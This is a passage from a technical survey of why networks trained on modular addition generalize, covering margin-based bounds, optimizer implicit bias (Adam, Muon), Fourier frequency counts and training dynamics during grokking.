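Mohamadi and colleagues use the same quadratic network as Morwani and colleagues but a different norm, the $\ell_\infty$ norm $\|\theta\|_\infty$, which is the size of the largest weight. They chose it because of its connection to Adam. The network has degree 3, so the normalized margin is $q_{\min}/\|\theta\|_\infty^3$.

They write down a network that adds every pair, using eight neurons for each $k$ from 0 to $p-1$. Its weights are sines and cosines, so none is larger than 1 in size. The groups of eight work as in the construction of Morwani and colleagues, and the scores are

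$$f(a,b)[c] = 4\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p} = \begin{cases}4p & \text{if } c\equiv a+b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $8p$ neurons, the normalized margin is therefore at least $4p$. For $p=97$, this is a margin of at least 388 with 776 neurons. When weights are at most 1, a single neuron can separate two scores by at most 8, so no network of this width can have a margin above $64p$. The largest possible margin on any training set is therefore of order $p$.

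The theorem covers networks whose width lies between $8p$ and a constant times $p$. With high probability over a random training set of $n$ pairs, every network that fits the training set with a normalized $\ell_\infty$ margin of order $p$ has a test error of at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{p^{5/3}}{n}}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The training procedure that found the network doesn't matter.

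The margin condition rules out memorization. With weights of at most 1, the lookup table has a margin of only 4, whatever $p$ is. The theorem also holds for a table filled with random answers, where no network can predict the unseen cells. Therefore no network of this width can fit many more than $p^{5/3}$ random answers with a margin of order $p$.

### Adding noise to the weights

The proof uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which relates test error to how much random noise the weights can tolerate. Suppose one adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and that with probability above one half no score changes by more than a quarter of the margin. The noisy network then still answers every training pair correctly, so the exact values of the weights matter only to a precision of about $\sigma$. In that case the test error is at most about

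$$4\sqrt{\frac{\|\theta\|^2/(2\sigma^2) + \log(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The network generalizes if it has many more training pairs than $\|\theta\|^2/\sigma^2$.

A network of width $h$ has $3hp$ weights, so if none exceeds 1, $\|\theta\|^2$ is at most $3hp$. We still need to find how large $\sigma$ can be. Mohamadi and colleagues first rewrite the network so that the output weights for each answer sum to zero, which cancels the average effect of the noise. For $\sigma$ above 1, the largest remaining change comes from products of three noise terms, one product per neuron. These products have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is of order $\sqrt h\,\sigma^3$ instead of $h\sigma^3$.

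A margin of size $\gamma$ therefore tolerates noise of about $\sigma = (\gamma/\sqrt h)^{1/3}$. With $h$ and $\gamma$ both of order $p$, $\sigma$ is of order $p^{1/6}$, and

$$\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{p^2}{p^{1/3}} = p^{5/3}.$$

Without the noise tolerance that the margin provides, the number of weights alone would give $p^2$, which is the whole table.

### The bound at p = 97

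For $p=97$, $p^{5/3}$ is about 2,050, or 22% of the 9,409 pairs, but the bound guarantees a low test error only with far more pairs than that. Even if all the hidden factors were 1, it would allow a test error of 74% with 3,764 training pairs and 47% with all 9,409. Guaranteeing an error of 10% would take $100\,p^{5/3}$ pairs, which is fewer than the table contains only when $p$ is above a million.

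The actual constants are much worse. The proof requires $\sigma$ to exceed the largest weight, and with its stated constants, the explicit cosine network meets this condition only for $p$ above roughly $10^{10}$. Proofs of this kind rarely try to keep constants small, so this threshold is weak evidence about real networks. The theorem is useful for the trend it establishes. The fraction of the table that suffices shrinks like $p^{-1/3}$, whereas an equivariant kernel method needs a constant fraction to reach a low squared loss.

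In experiments, too, the fraction of the addition table needed for training shrinks as $p$ grows. Mohamadi and colleagues report that their runs support the $p^{5/3}$ rate. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, 2026) trained ReLU networks with weight decay on modular addition and recorded the smallest fraction of the table at which all five random seeds reached 100% test accuracy. The last column compares their measurements with the theorem's rate.

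| $p$ | Smallest fraction | Training pairs | Training pairs divided by $p^{5/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0.33 | 728 | 1.19 |
| 79 | 0.25 | 1,560 | 1.07 |
| 113 | 0.23 | 2,936 | 1.11 |
| 211 | 0.20 | 8,904 | 1.19 |

From the first row to the last, the number of pairs grows like $p^{1.67}$, which matches the exponent 5/3 almost exactly. The match is partly luck, since neighbouring rows give exponents between 1.47 and 1.78, and $p^{3/2}\log p$ fits about as well. Gu and colleagues say that four values of $p$ show a decline but not its shape. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so thresholds that grew more slowly than $p^{5/3}$ would not contradict it.

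### A cleaner comparison in regression

The classification theorem bounds the error rate, while the kernel theorem bounds only the squared loss, so together they do not prove that accuracy rises when the network leaves the kernel regime.

In the regression version of the task, where the network scores triples $(a,b,k)$, both bounds concern squared loss. Mohamadi and colleagues consider networks of width at least $8p$ that have zero training loss and whose largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. With high probability, the test loss of every such network, as a share of the zero predictor's loss, is at most on the order of

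$$\frac{p^2}{n}\log^3 n .$$

About $p^2$ of the $p^3$ triples are therefore enough, up to logarithmic factors. For $p=97$ that is 9,409 of 912,673 triples, or about 1%. With so few triples, any equivariant kernel method has at least 98% of the zero predictor's loss. In classification, $p^2$ triples would correspond to only about $p$ pairs.

A low loss here also implies high accuracy. To get a pair wrong, the network must score some wrong answer at least as high as the correct one. The two targets are $p$ and 0, so the squared errors on these two triples add up to at least $p^2/2$. The error rate is therefore at most twice the relative loss, so a network with 5% of the zero predictor's loss gets at most 10% of pairs wrong.

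The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of networks with bounded weights, which measures how well they can fit random signs. For width $h$ and weights of at most $R$, the complexity is at most $324\,h\sqrt p\,R^3/\sqrt n$. A theorem of Srebro et al. (2010) shows that when the training loss is zero, the test loss is at most on the order of the square of this complexity, up to logarithmic factors. Extra width does not loosen this bound, because copying the cosine neurons $h/(8p)$ times lets every weight shrink by a factor of the cube root of the number of copies, which keeps $R^6h^2$ at about $64p^2$.

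The logarithmic factor also matters, since $\log^3 n$ is about 770 at $n=9{,}409$. Even with a constant of 1, the bound improves on the zero predictor only for $p$ above about 30,000. The separation from kernel methods is therefore proven only for large $p$, and at $p=97$ only the kernel side of the comparison is informative.

### From good solutions to trained networks

Both upper bounds apply to networks that already have a large margin or small weights. They show that such networks exist and generalize, but not that ordinary training produces them.

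Mohamadi and colleagues also claim that their bound, combined with Lyu and Li's theorem on margin growth, shows that gradient descent with enough data eventually finds a generalizing solution. The two theorems don't fully support this claim. Lyu and Li prove convergence to the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem for the $L^2$ norm, and a KKT point can have a small margin. A large $L^2$ margin also doesn't guarantee a large $\ell_\infty$ margin, since one unusually large weight can raise the $\ell_\infty$ norm a lot while barely changing the $L^2$ norm of a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

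An explicit $\ell_\infty$ penalty removes the difference in norms. A theorem by Wei and colleagues, which holds for any norm, implies that the minimum of the cross-entropy loss plus a small enough $\ell_\infty$ penalty has nearly the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin. Experiments are needed to check whether gradient descent reaches that minimum.

In regression, Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks of width $4p$ by gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ penalty of strength $10^{-4}$. They used $2p^{2.25}$ triples, which would be about 59,000, or 6.5% of the total, at $p=97$. The networks fitted the training data and later generalized, and their largest weight stayed about the same as $p$ grew, as it does in the explicit construction. This is good evidence that the regression theorem's assumption is realistic under this penalty. Without the penalty, a small number of weights grew with $p$. Mohamadi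 and colleagues consider this unimportant for the overall behaviour, and they may be right, but the theorem depends on the largest weight, so even a few growing weights weaken its guarantee.

The classification runs used $2p^{5/3}$ pairs, a penalty of strength $10^{-20}$, and gradient descent with the learning rate divided by the gradient norm. The largest weight again did not grow with $p$, but this is weaker evidence here because the normalized margin also depends on the scores, and under cross-entropy the size of the weights depends on training time. A penalty this weak also has little influence until the gradient of the loss is about as small, which requires margins of around 46. These runs are therefore close to training without regularization, for which the available theory concerns the $L^2$ margin.

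### Bounds for sine networks

Replacing the squares with sines makes the task much easier to learn from few pairs, for a reason unrelated to margins. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* studies the network $V\sin(Wx)$, where $x$ counts how often each number occurs in the input. Two hidden units are enough for the task. One computes $\sin(2\pi(a+b)/p)$. The other computes the cosine of the same angle, because adding $\pi/4$ to each of its input weights shifts the angle by $\pi/2$ in total. The output weights combine the two into $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/p)$ for each answer $c$.

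Such a network has only $4p$ weights. The paper proves that every constant-width sine network that fits its training data has test error at most $\tilde O(\sqrt{p/n})$, so about $p$ examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. This nearly matches the paper's lower bound of order $p$ for learners that treat the answer labels symmetrically. For width $d$ the bound is $\tilde O(\sqrt{dp/n})$, which also holds for ReLU networks. Once $d$ is of order $p$, this bound requires about $p^2$ examples, so it is useless for sums of two numbers, where there are only $p^2$ possible pairs.

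For sine networks of any width of at least $2p$, the paper divides the smallest training margin by the largest sum of absolute output weights for any single answer. If this ratio is at least a constant, the test error is at most $\tilde O(p/\sqrt n)$.

This bound doesn't limit the width from above, unlike that of Mohamadi and colleagues, but it is weaker for inputs of two numbers. It falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds $p^2$, the number of ordered pairs. With three or more numbers there are at least $p^3$ inputs, so $n$ can exceed $p^2$ while most inputs remain unseen.

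The margin bound for ReLU networks is even looser. For sums of two numbers, the factor in front of $p/\sqrt n$ is about 2,600, and the theorem requires more than a million hidden units at $p=97$. The paper attributes both large numbers to the network used in the proof, and reports that trained ReLU networks have much larger margins at much smaller widths.

The paper's experiments link margins to accuracy more directly than the bounds do. The researchers trained wide networks with Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes the update of each weight matrix, and varied the weight decay. Within a moderate range, stronger decay increased both normalized margins and test accuracy for sine and ReLU networks. With very strong decay, training accuracy fell and generalization got worse. The margin in these plots is the 0.5th percentile over the training examples, which is less sensitive to a few outliers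 than the minimum. Weight decay also changes other properties of a network, so the plots don't establish that larger margins caused the higher accuracy.

### How many tables fit the training pairs

Without some preference among solutions, a partial table barely constrains its missing cells. The addition table mod $p$ is a Latin square, a $p\times p$ table in which every symbol occurs exactly once in each row and column. Gu and colleagues use the fact that there are at least $(p!)^{2p}/p^{p^2}$ Latin squares of order $p$. For $p=97$, there are at most $97^{3764}$ ways to fill any chosen 3,764 cells. Dividing the lower bound on Latin squares by this number shows that a partial table of this size has, on average, more than $10^{3{,}000}$ completions that are Latin squares.

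They use this count to prove a theorem about learners. Suppose the true table is a uniformly random Latin square and the learner sees a fixed fraction of its cells. As $p$ grows, the probability that the learner reaches any fixed positive accuracy on the other cells goes to zero. This holds for every learner, including one that finds the maximum-margin solution exactly. So a large training margin can lead to good generalization only if the true table is special in some way.

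For addition, they prove that the maximum-margin solution does generalize from a partial table. Their network has one hidden ReLU layer and separate embedding weights for the two inputs:

$$F(a,b) = A\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(E_U(a)+E_V(b))\big).$$

The theorem covers all global solutions of the maximum-margin problem on the observed cells, for the $L^2$ norm that ordinary weight decay penalizes. There may be many such solutions, and they can disagree on unseen cells. If a fixed fraction of the cells, chosen at random, is observed and $p$ grows, the accuracy of even the worst solution on unseen cells converges to 1 in probability. The same holds for the addition tables of all finite abelian groups, where the order of addition doesn't matter.

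The proof starts from a cheap network $F^*$ that computes the whole addition table with on the order of $\log p$ hidden units. On every cell, its correct answer leads each wrong answer by between 1 and 9. Since $F^*$ also fits the observed cells with a margin of at least 1, no minimum-norm solution $F$ can have a larger norm than it does. Gu and colleagues then look at the combination

$$D = 9F - F^* .$$

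On an observed cell, $F$ gives the correct answer a lead of at least 1, so $9F$ gives it a lead of at least 9. Subtracting $F^*$ reduces that lead by at most 9, so no wrong answer scores above the correct one in $D$. On an unseen cell that $F$ gets wrong, some wrong answer scores at least as high as the correct one, and subtracting $F^*$ gives that wrong answer a lead of at least 1 in $D$. If $F$ made many errors, $D$ would be a network of modest norm that agrees with all the observed cells but is wrong by a margin of at least 1 on a constant fraction of the table.

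It remains to show that such a $D$ almost never exists. Networks with modest norm can produce only $e^{o(p^2)}$ different error patterns. If a pattern covers a constant fraction of the table, a random choice of observed cells misses it entirely with probability at most $e^{-cp^2}$, for some constant $c>0$. The product of these two bounds tends to zero as $p$ grows, so with high probability the observed cells include at least one cell from every such pattern.

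Unlike the bounds by Mohamadi and colleagues, this result covers ReLU units and the $L^2$ norm, but it gives no rate. Tracking the terms in the proof suggests that about $p^{3/2}\log^3 p$ cells might be enough, though Gu and colleagues state this only as a question. That is more cells than the whole table contains until $p$ is above about 20 million. The theorem also concerns global solutions of the margin problem, so it does not close the gap between these and the KKT points that training reaches.

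To compare addition with other Latin squares at $p=97$, they trained ReLU networks of width 512 on 30% of the cells, using gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. In 30 runs on addition tables with scrambled names for the numbers, every network first memorized the training cells and later generalized, with final test accuracies between 97% and 100%. In 24 runs on Latin squares assembled from random matchings, every network fitted the training cells but ended with a test accuracy below 0.14%, worse than the 1% expected from guessing. A network can do worse than chance by repeating an answer it has already seen in the same row or column, which is always wrong in a Latin square.

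The random choice of cells is also essential. Gu and colleagues reproduce earlier measurements on transformers trained on addition mod 97 with a square block of the table left out of the training set. Accuracy levelled off at 99% for a block 30 numbers wide, 77% for one 50 wide and 57% for one 60 wide. The same setup reached 100% with a random split of the same size.

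## How far trained networks match the maximum-margin prediction

The maximum-margin solution depends on the norm used to normalize the margin, and that norm depends partly on the optimizer. Suppose a linear classifier starts from zero weights and trains on a single example, the input $(1, 2)$ with label $+1$. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction $(1, 2)$. Sign gradient descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves both weights equally and reaches the direction $(1, 1)$. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient and reaches the direction $(0, 1)$. All three solutions classify the training example correctly, but on the new input $(3, -2)$ the sign gradient descent solution predicts $+1$ and the other two predict $-1$.

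| Norm of the weights | Method | Direction reached | Score on $(3, -2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, the Euclidean length | Gradient descent | $(1, 2)$ | −1 |
| $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values | Coordinate descent | $(0, 1)$ | −2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, the largest absolute value | Sign gradient descent | $(1, 1)$ | +1 |

The direction $(1,1)$ has the largest margin under the max norm, and $(1,2)$ has the largest under the Euclidean norm. If the largest weight is 1, their margins are 3 and 2.5. If the Euclidean length is 1, their margins are 2.12 and 2.24.

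### Steepest descent in a general norm

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, treat the three methods as cases of steepest descent. For a chosen norm $\|\cdot\|$, each step is the one that lowers the loss most, to first order, among all steps of a given size in that norm:

$$\Delta\theta = \arg\min_{\|u\|\le\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_\star}\langle u, \nabla\mathcal{L}\rangle, \qquad \|z\|_\star = \max_{\|v\|=1}|\langle z, v\rangle| .$$

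The dual norm $\|\cdot\|_\star$ sets the length of the step. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other.

Lyu and Li had proved for gradient flow that a smoothed normalized margin never falls once the loss is below 1. Tsilivis and colleagues prove the same for every norm, with infinitely small steps, if the norm in the margin is the one that defines the optimizer. Their argument is also shorter, because it needs no split into scaling and change of direction. The weights move at speed $\|\dot\theta\| = \|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_\star$, and the loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$. For a homogeneous network of degree $L$,

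$$L\,\mathcal{L}\log\tfrac{1}{\mathcal{L}} \ \le\ \langle\theta, -\nabla\mathcal{L}\rangle \ \le\ \|\theta\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_\star ,$$

where the left side comes from homogeneity and the right side from the definition of the dual norm. Together these give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{\|\dot\theta\|^2}{\mathcal{L}\log\frac1{\mathcal{L}}} \ \ge\ \frac{L\,\|\dot\theta\|}{\|\theta\|} \ \ge\ \frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|^L .$$

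The numerator of $\log\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}}/\|\theta\|^L$ therefore always grows at least as fast, in relative terms, as the denominator. With a different norm in the denominator, the chain of inequalities no longer holds, and the margin in that norm can fall.

They also prove that every limit point of the weights' direction is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem in the optimizer's norm. The theorem covers ReLU networks without biases or skip connections, and it extends to cross-entropy with many classes. (The paper names each margin after the dual norm, so the margin it calls $\ell_1$ for sign gradient descent is the $\ell_\infty$ margin here.)

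### Adam, AdamW and Muon

Most grokking experiments use Adam or AdamW, which resemble sign gradient descent. They rescale each gradient entry, so every weight takes steps of similar length. Zhang and co-workers proved in 2024 that Adam maximizes the $\ell_\infty$ margin of a linear classifier. Xie and Li showed, also in 2024, that limit points of AdamW are KKT points of a different problem, that of minimizing the loss subject to a bound on the largest weight.

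If each AdamW step moves a weight by at most $\eta$ and decay shrinks it by $\eta\lambda|\theta|$, the two balance at $|\theta| = 1/\lambda$, which gives the bound. With $\lambda = 1$, a common setting for transformers on modular addition, no weight would settle much above 1. AdamW's decay therefore limits the largest weight, whereas gradient descent with a squared-norm penalty in the loss limits the Euclidean norm.

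*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended the result on Adam beyond linear models. If the direction of the weights converges, Adam converges to the direction of a KKT point of the $\ell_\infty$ margin problem. Under the same condition, Muon converges to the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem defined by the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices (a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector). The choice of optimizer also determined which margin grew in the paper's experiments.

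The theorem's assumptions exclude most grokking runs. The network must be smooth, which allows squared units but not ReLU, and there must be only two classes. The learning rate must fall faster than $t^{-1/2}$ for a network of degree 2 and faster than $t^{-2/3}$ for degree 3, which rules out a constant rate, but its sum over all steps must still be infinite. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the limit has a positive margin.

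Gronich and Vardi also assume that Adam runs without its small constant $\epsilon$, which they consider negligible in practice throughout training. An earlier analysis by Wang and co-workers included $\epsilon$ and found that Adam is biased towards maximizing the $\ell_2$ margin, as gradient descent is, because the gradients eventually become much smaller than $\epsilon$.

In long grokking runs, the gradients can become so small that Adam's $\epsilon$ is no longer negligible. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a network of 128 squared units on addition mod 97 with full-batch AdamW and squared loss. By step 20,000, Adam's running estimate of the gradient size had fallen below $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ for at least 87% of the weights. From then on, AdamW behaved much like gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of $10^{-3}/10^{-8} = 10^5$. When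 they continued the runs with momentum gradient descent at that rate, the first-layer weights ended up with almost the same norm and spectrum as under AdamW. Gradients can also become this small under cross-entropy once the margins are large, since they shrink exponentially with the margin. AdamW may therefore favour the $\ell_\infty$ norm early in an experiment and the $\ell_2$ norm later.

### What the norm implies for the number of frequencies

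The Fourier theorem of Morwani and colleagues uses the $L_{2,3}$ norm instead of either of these. Because this norm depends only on the sum of the neurons' cubed norms, a network can spread a fixed norm over neurons of new frequencies without reducing the expected margin. Under the plain $L_2$ norm, spreading a fixed norm over $n$ equal neurons instead of one reduces the expected margin by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

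The mod 113 transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies. If a quadratic network used these frequencies at equal strength, with eight neurons for each, the correct answer would score 5 in suitable units, and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, would score 2.59. The table compares this network with one that uses a single frequency and one that uses all 56.

| Frequencies mod 113 | $L_{2,3}$ margin, as a share of the maximum | $L_2$ margin, relative to the network with all 56 |
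|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 48% | 1.6 |
| 56 | 100% | 1 |

Using five frequencies halves the network's margin in the $L_{2,3}$ norm, but the network with five frequencies has the larger margin in the $L_2$ norm. A network with a single frequency has a poor margin in both norms.

The calculation suggests, but does not prove, that plain $L_2$ regularization should favour a moderate number of frequencies in this network. It compares only three networks of one form, and the proof by Morwani and colleagues does not carry over to the $L_2$ norm. The calculation also has little direct bearing on AdamW. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, adding neurons need not increase the norm, and the network that Mohamadi and colleagues constructed for that norm contains every frequency.

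### How many frequencies networks learn

Transformers use far fewer than the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies that the theorem requires. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that the networks of Nanda and colleagues use three to eight, and attributes the difference to the architecture. Its experiments used fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers, trained on all pairs with $L_2$ regularization. The inputs were either one-hot vectors (all zeros except for a single 1) or passed through a trainable embedding, which assigns each number a vector of length 128.

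Fully connected networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned all $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ frequencies for modulus $n$. Networks with a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer learned far fewer. Their number of frequencies grew roughly like $\log n$ across moduli spanning several orders of magnitude, including primes, powers of 2 and highly composite numbers.

A theorem in the paper shows why so few suffice. Suppose a network adds up $m$ cosines with equal weight and frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ if

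$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 113$, four frequencies have a 50% chance of giving a lead of at least a tenth of the correct score. For $n = 1{,}013$, six are enough for the same chance, whereas the maximum-margin network would need 506.

The paper describes the resulting method as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus has no such factors, but a ReLU neuron with one frequency is active only for inputs whose sum is close to certain values on that frequency's circle. Each frequency therefore narrows the answer to a rough group of candidates, and a few frequencies together leave one.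 When the modulus was 66, networks tended to use frequencies that divide it, which give exact groups.

This explains why a handful of frequencies is enough for correct answers, but not why networks stop there when more frequencies would enlarge the gap between correct and wrong scores. The researchers write that they do not know what causes the change.

The $L_2$ calculation suggests one possible cause. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs has degree 2. If one frequency contributes strength $s$ to the scores, its input and output weights can each have a squared norm proportional to $s$. The total squared norm is then proportional to the total strength, regardless of how many frequencies share it. An embedding or a second hidden layer raises the degree to 3, and the squared norm per frequency becomes proportional to $s^{2/3}$. For the same total strength, 56 frequencies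 then need more than twice the squared norm that five do. Both of the changes that reduced the number of frequencies in the experiments let the network lower its norm in this way by using fewer frequencies.

This is also an inference, and evidence from the quadratic network only partly supports it. That network has degree 3 even with one-hot inputs, so the same reasoning predicts few frequencies under ordinary weight decay. Mehendale and Chopra trained it with cross-entropy and AdamW, then counted how many of the first weight matrix's strongest singular directions they had to keep for the outputs to change by less than 10%. Around the time of generalization, they had to keep about 120 of the 128 directions. By the end of training, the number was 81 at one learning rate and 70 at a higher one. Each frequency takes up to four directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the two inputs, so this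 leaves room for about 20 of the 48 frequencies mod 97. The number of directions falls, as the inference predicts, but there is still room for many more than a few frequencies.

In their transformer, 8 to 13 directions per weight matrix were enough after generalization. If each frequency needs one direction for its sine and one for its cosine, that is about four to six frequencies, in line with the earlier counts.

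The maximum-margin prediction holds in full for one-hidden-layer networks with the matching norm. The theorem does not cover transformers, and there only the cosine shape of the features matches the prediction. The prediction therefore accounts better for the cosines that Nanda and colleagues found than for the number of them.

### How a neuron acquires its frequency

*Alternating Gradient Flows* analyses the quadratic network under squared loss, on all $p^2$ pairs, from very small starting weights. At first every neuron is too small to affect the output, so the error the network is trying to reduce stays almost constant. Each neuron then moves to increase its utility, the average agreement between its own output and that error:

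$$\mathcal{U}(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle f_i(x;\theta_i),\ r(x)\rangle\big],$$

where $f_i$ is the neuron's output and $r$ is the target minus the network's current output. While a neuron is small, its direction changes much faster than its size. It therefore first turns towards a direction of high utility, then grows slowly, and then suddenly becomes large enough to lower the loss.

For one-hot inputs, the direction of highest utility is exactly the single-frequency neuron that Morwani and colleagues found to be optimal for the margin. The two agree because a neuron's utility at this stage is its expected averaged margin multiplied by $\frac{p-1}{p}$. The paper's maximum utility, $\sqrt{2/(27p^3)}$, equals the maximum margin in the Fourier theorem times the same factor.

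Training in this setting thus increases a neuron's expected margin from the first step, even though the loss is squared error and the network has not yet fitted any data. Cosines in a trained network are therefore weak evidence that training maximized the whole network's margin.

The paper also predicts the order in which frequencies appear, but this requires a more general input, which represents the number $a$ by a fixed pattern of length $p$ shifted by $a$ places. After one group of neurons has learned the strongest wave in the pattern, that wave disappears from the error, and the remaining neurons learn the next strongest. In an experiment with $p = 20$ and three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, the theory predicts that the loss starts at 6.56 and drops in steps to 1.56, 0.31 and 0. The lower bound on the time until a wave appears grows as the inverse cube of its strength, so halving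 the strength multiplies the bound by eight.

A one-hot input contains all frequencies at equal strength, so the theory does not predict the order in which the network learns them. That order must depend on the random starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* also trains on every pair, which leaves no unseen data. It explains the features without appealing to margin maximization, and it does not address the delay before generalization.

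*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the role of the starting weights for one-hot inputs, with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. It begins from statistics of the training data. Given $a$, the pairs of $b$ and correct answer form a simple shift, since the answer is always $b$ moved by $a$ places. Every shift acts on a wave by changing only its phase, so waves are the natural coordinates for the early gradients, and the paper does not need to assume Fourier features in advance. To leading order, the strengths of each frequency $r$ in one neuron then evolve independently of the other frequencies:

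$$\dot{\hat u}_r \approx C\,\hat w_r\,\overline{\hat v_r} - \lambda\hat u_r ,$$

with similar equations for $\hat v_r$ and $\hat w_r$. Here the bar means the mirror image of the phase, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the data and the activation function.

If all three strengths equal $x$ and their phases are aligned, the training dynamics reduce to $\dot x = Cx^2 - \lambda x$. The strength grows faster and faster if it starts above $\lambda/C$ and decays to zero if it starts below. Weight decay therefore creates a threshold, and the frequency that starts above it and grows fastest takes over the neuron.

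One test of this used the full addition table mod 7 and 50 neurons with the GELU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted that frequency for 93% of them. In larger networks trained on addition mod 113 with 10% random labels, weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero, while a few grew and became nearly pure waves. A network trained without weight decay fitted its training data but got none of the unseen pairs right.

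The approximation holds for small weights, and the paper doesn't claim that it describes all of training. In this approximation, weight decay removes neurons early, whereas in the margin account of Lyu and colleagues, it slowly ends a kernel phase caused by large starting weights. The two theories cover different starting conditions, so both could be right.

The paper extends its method to the XOR operation on 64 numbers, which adds their binary digits without carrying. It predicts that the weights will become Hadamard functions, patterns that take only the values $+1$ and $-1$, and finds them in trained networks. This does not separate the two explanations either, because margin maximization predicts the same neurons. The 64 numbers form a finite group under XOR, its irreducible representations are exactly these patterns, and it satisfies the condition of the group theorem by Morwani and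 colleagues. The two explanations differ on how many patterns the network uses, since only the margin theorem requires all 63 nontrivial ones.

### Features that change while the loss stays flat

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, ask whether a network that has fitted its training data can still learn useful features while its training loss stays almost constant at a positive level. They trained ReLU networks with 512 hidden units on addition mod 31. They updated the hidden layer with orthogonalized steps like Muon's, but without momentum, and the output layer with gradient steps of fixed length. With these updates and weight decay, the weights keep moving however small the gradient becomes.

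In each of 20 new networks, training accuracy stayed at 100% and training cross-entropy varied by less than 8% between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window chosen before the runs. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

The share of the hidden units' variation that depends only on the sum $a+b$ rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even the maximum-margin quadratic network reaches only 0.4 on this measure, because squaring a sum of two waves also creates waves in $a-b$, $2a$ and $2b$. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the hidden units, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the features were good enough well before the network used them correctly.

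They also prove that such windows exist for starting weights they construct. In one theorem, accuracy on unseen pairs goes from zero to one while the loss stays within 0.0201 of $\log p$, the loss of a network that gives every answer the same probability. Another theorem allows the loss to be arbitrarily small. They do not prove that training from ordinary random weights reaches these starting points. The evidence for that case comes from experiments.

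The result refines the margin account but does not refute it. Lyu and Li's theorem on margin growth requires a loss below 1, and $\log p$ is 4.6 for $p = 101$, so their theorem does not apply to the setting of the high-loss theorem. The normalized margin, which is the margin divided by the norm, can also rise while the loss stays flat if the weights shrink and the scores stay the same. The hidden layers in these experiments started with enlarged weights and decay, so this is plausible, but the loss curves alone cannot confirm it.

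When a one-block transformer was trained on addition mod 89 and mod 113, its training loss rose while its accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100%. The network multiplied its scores by an adjustable factor that slowly decayed. Lowering this factor raises the cross-entropy without changing any prediction, so the raw loss is a poor measure of progress here.

### Simplification after generalization

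A network with few frequencies has weight matrices of low effective rank, meaning that a few singular directions account for most of each matrix's norm. If the preference for a simple solution drove generalization, the effective rank should fall before or during the rise in test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra tested this on a one-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy and AdamW on 30% of the pairs mod 97. All their networks fitted the training data within 250 steps, and almost all later generalized, first reaching 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

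The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the hidden units fell most steeply about 900 steps after that point, however late the point was. It fell by about 60% in networks that generalized and by 15 to 23% in networks that only memorized. The number of directions needed to preserve the outputs also dropped around the transition, from 27–53 per matrix to 8–13. Mehendale and Chopra used the outputs rather than accuracy to judge this because, once margins are large, one can delete many directions without changing any prediction, even if the outputs still depend on them.

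They then imposed low rank from the start by writing a matrix as a product of two smaller ones. This factorization also changes how the matrix trains, so they compared each capped network with one that used the same factorization at full rank. Capping the matrix into the hidden units at rank 32, 24 or 16 never made the network generalize earlier on average, although the final solution needed at most 13 directions. Capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing. The low-rank structure seems to result from finding the solution, and the network apparently needs the extra directions to find it.

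Margins in the quadratic network also continued to grow after generalization. In the cross-entropy runs at a learning rate of 0.003, the median margin was 3.8 at the last checkpoint before test accuracy reached 95%, 5.9 at the next, and 9.4 at the end. These are raw medians, while the theorems concern the smallest margin divided by a power of the norm, so they do not measure how close a network came to the optimum. But they fit the generalization bound of Mohamadi and colleagues, which requires a margin of the right order but not the largest one. A network can start answering unseen pairs correctly while still far from the end point that the Fourier theorem describes.

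## Delayed generalization in regression, where there is no classification margin

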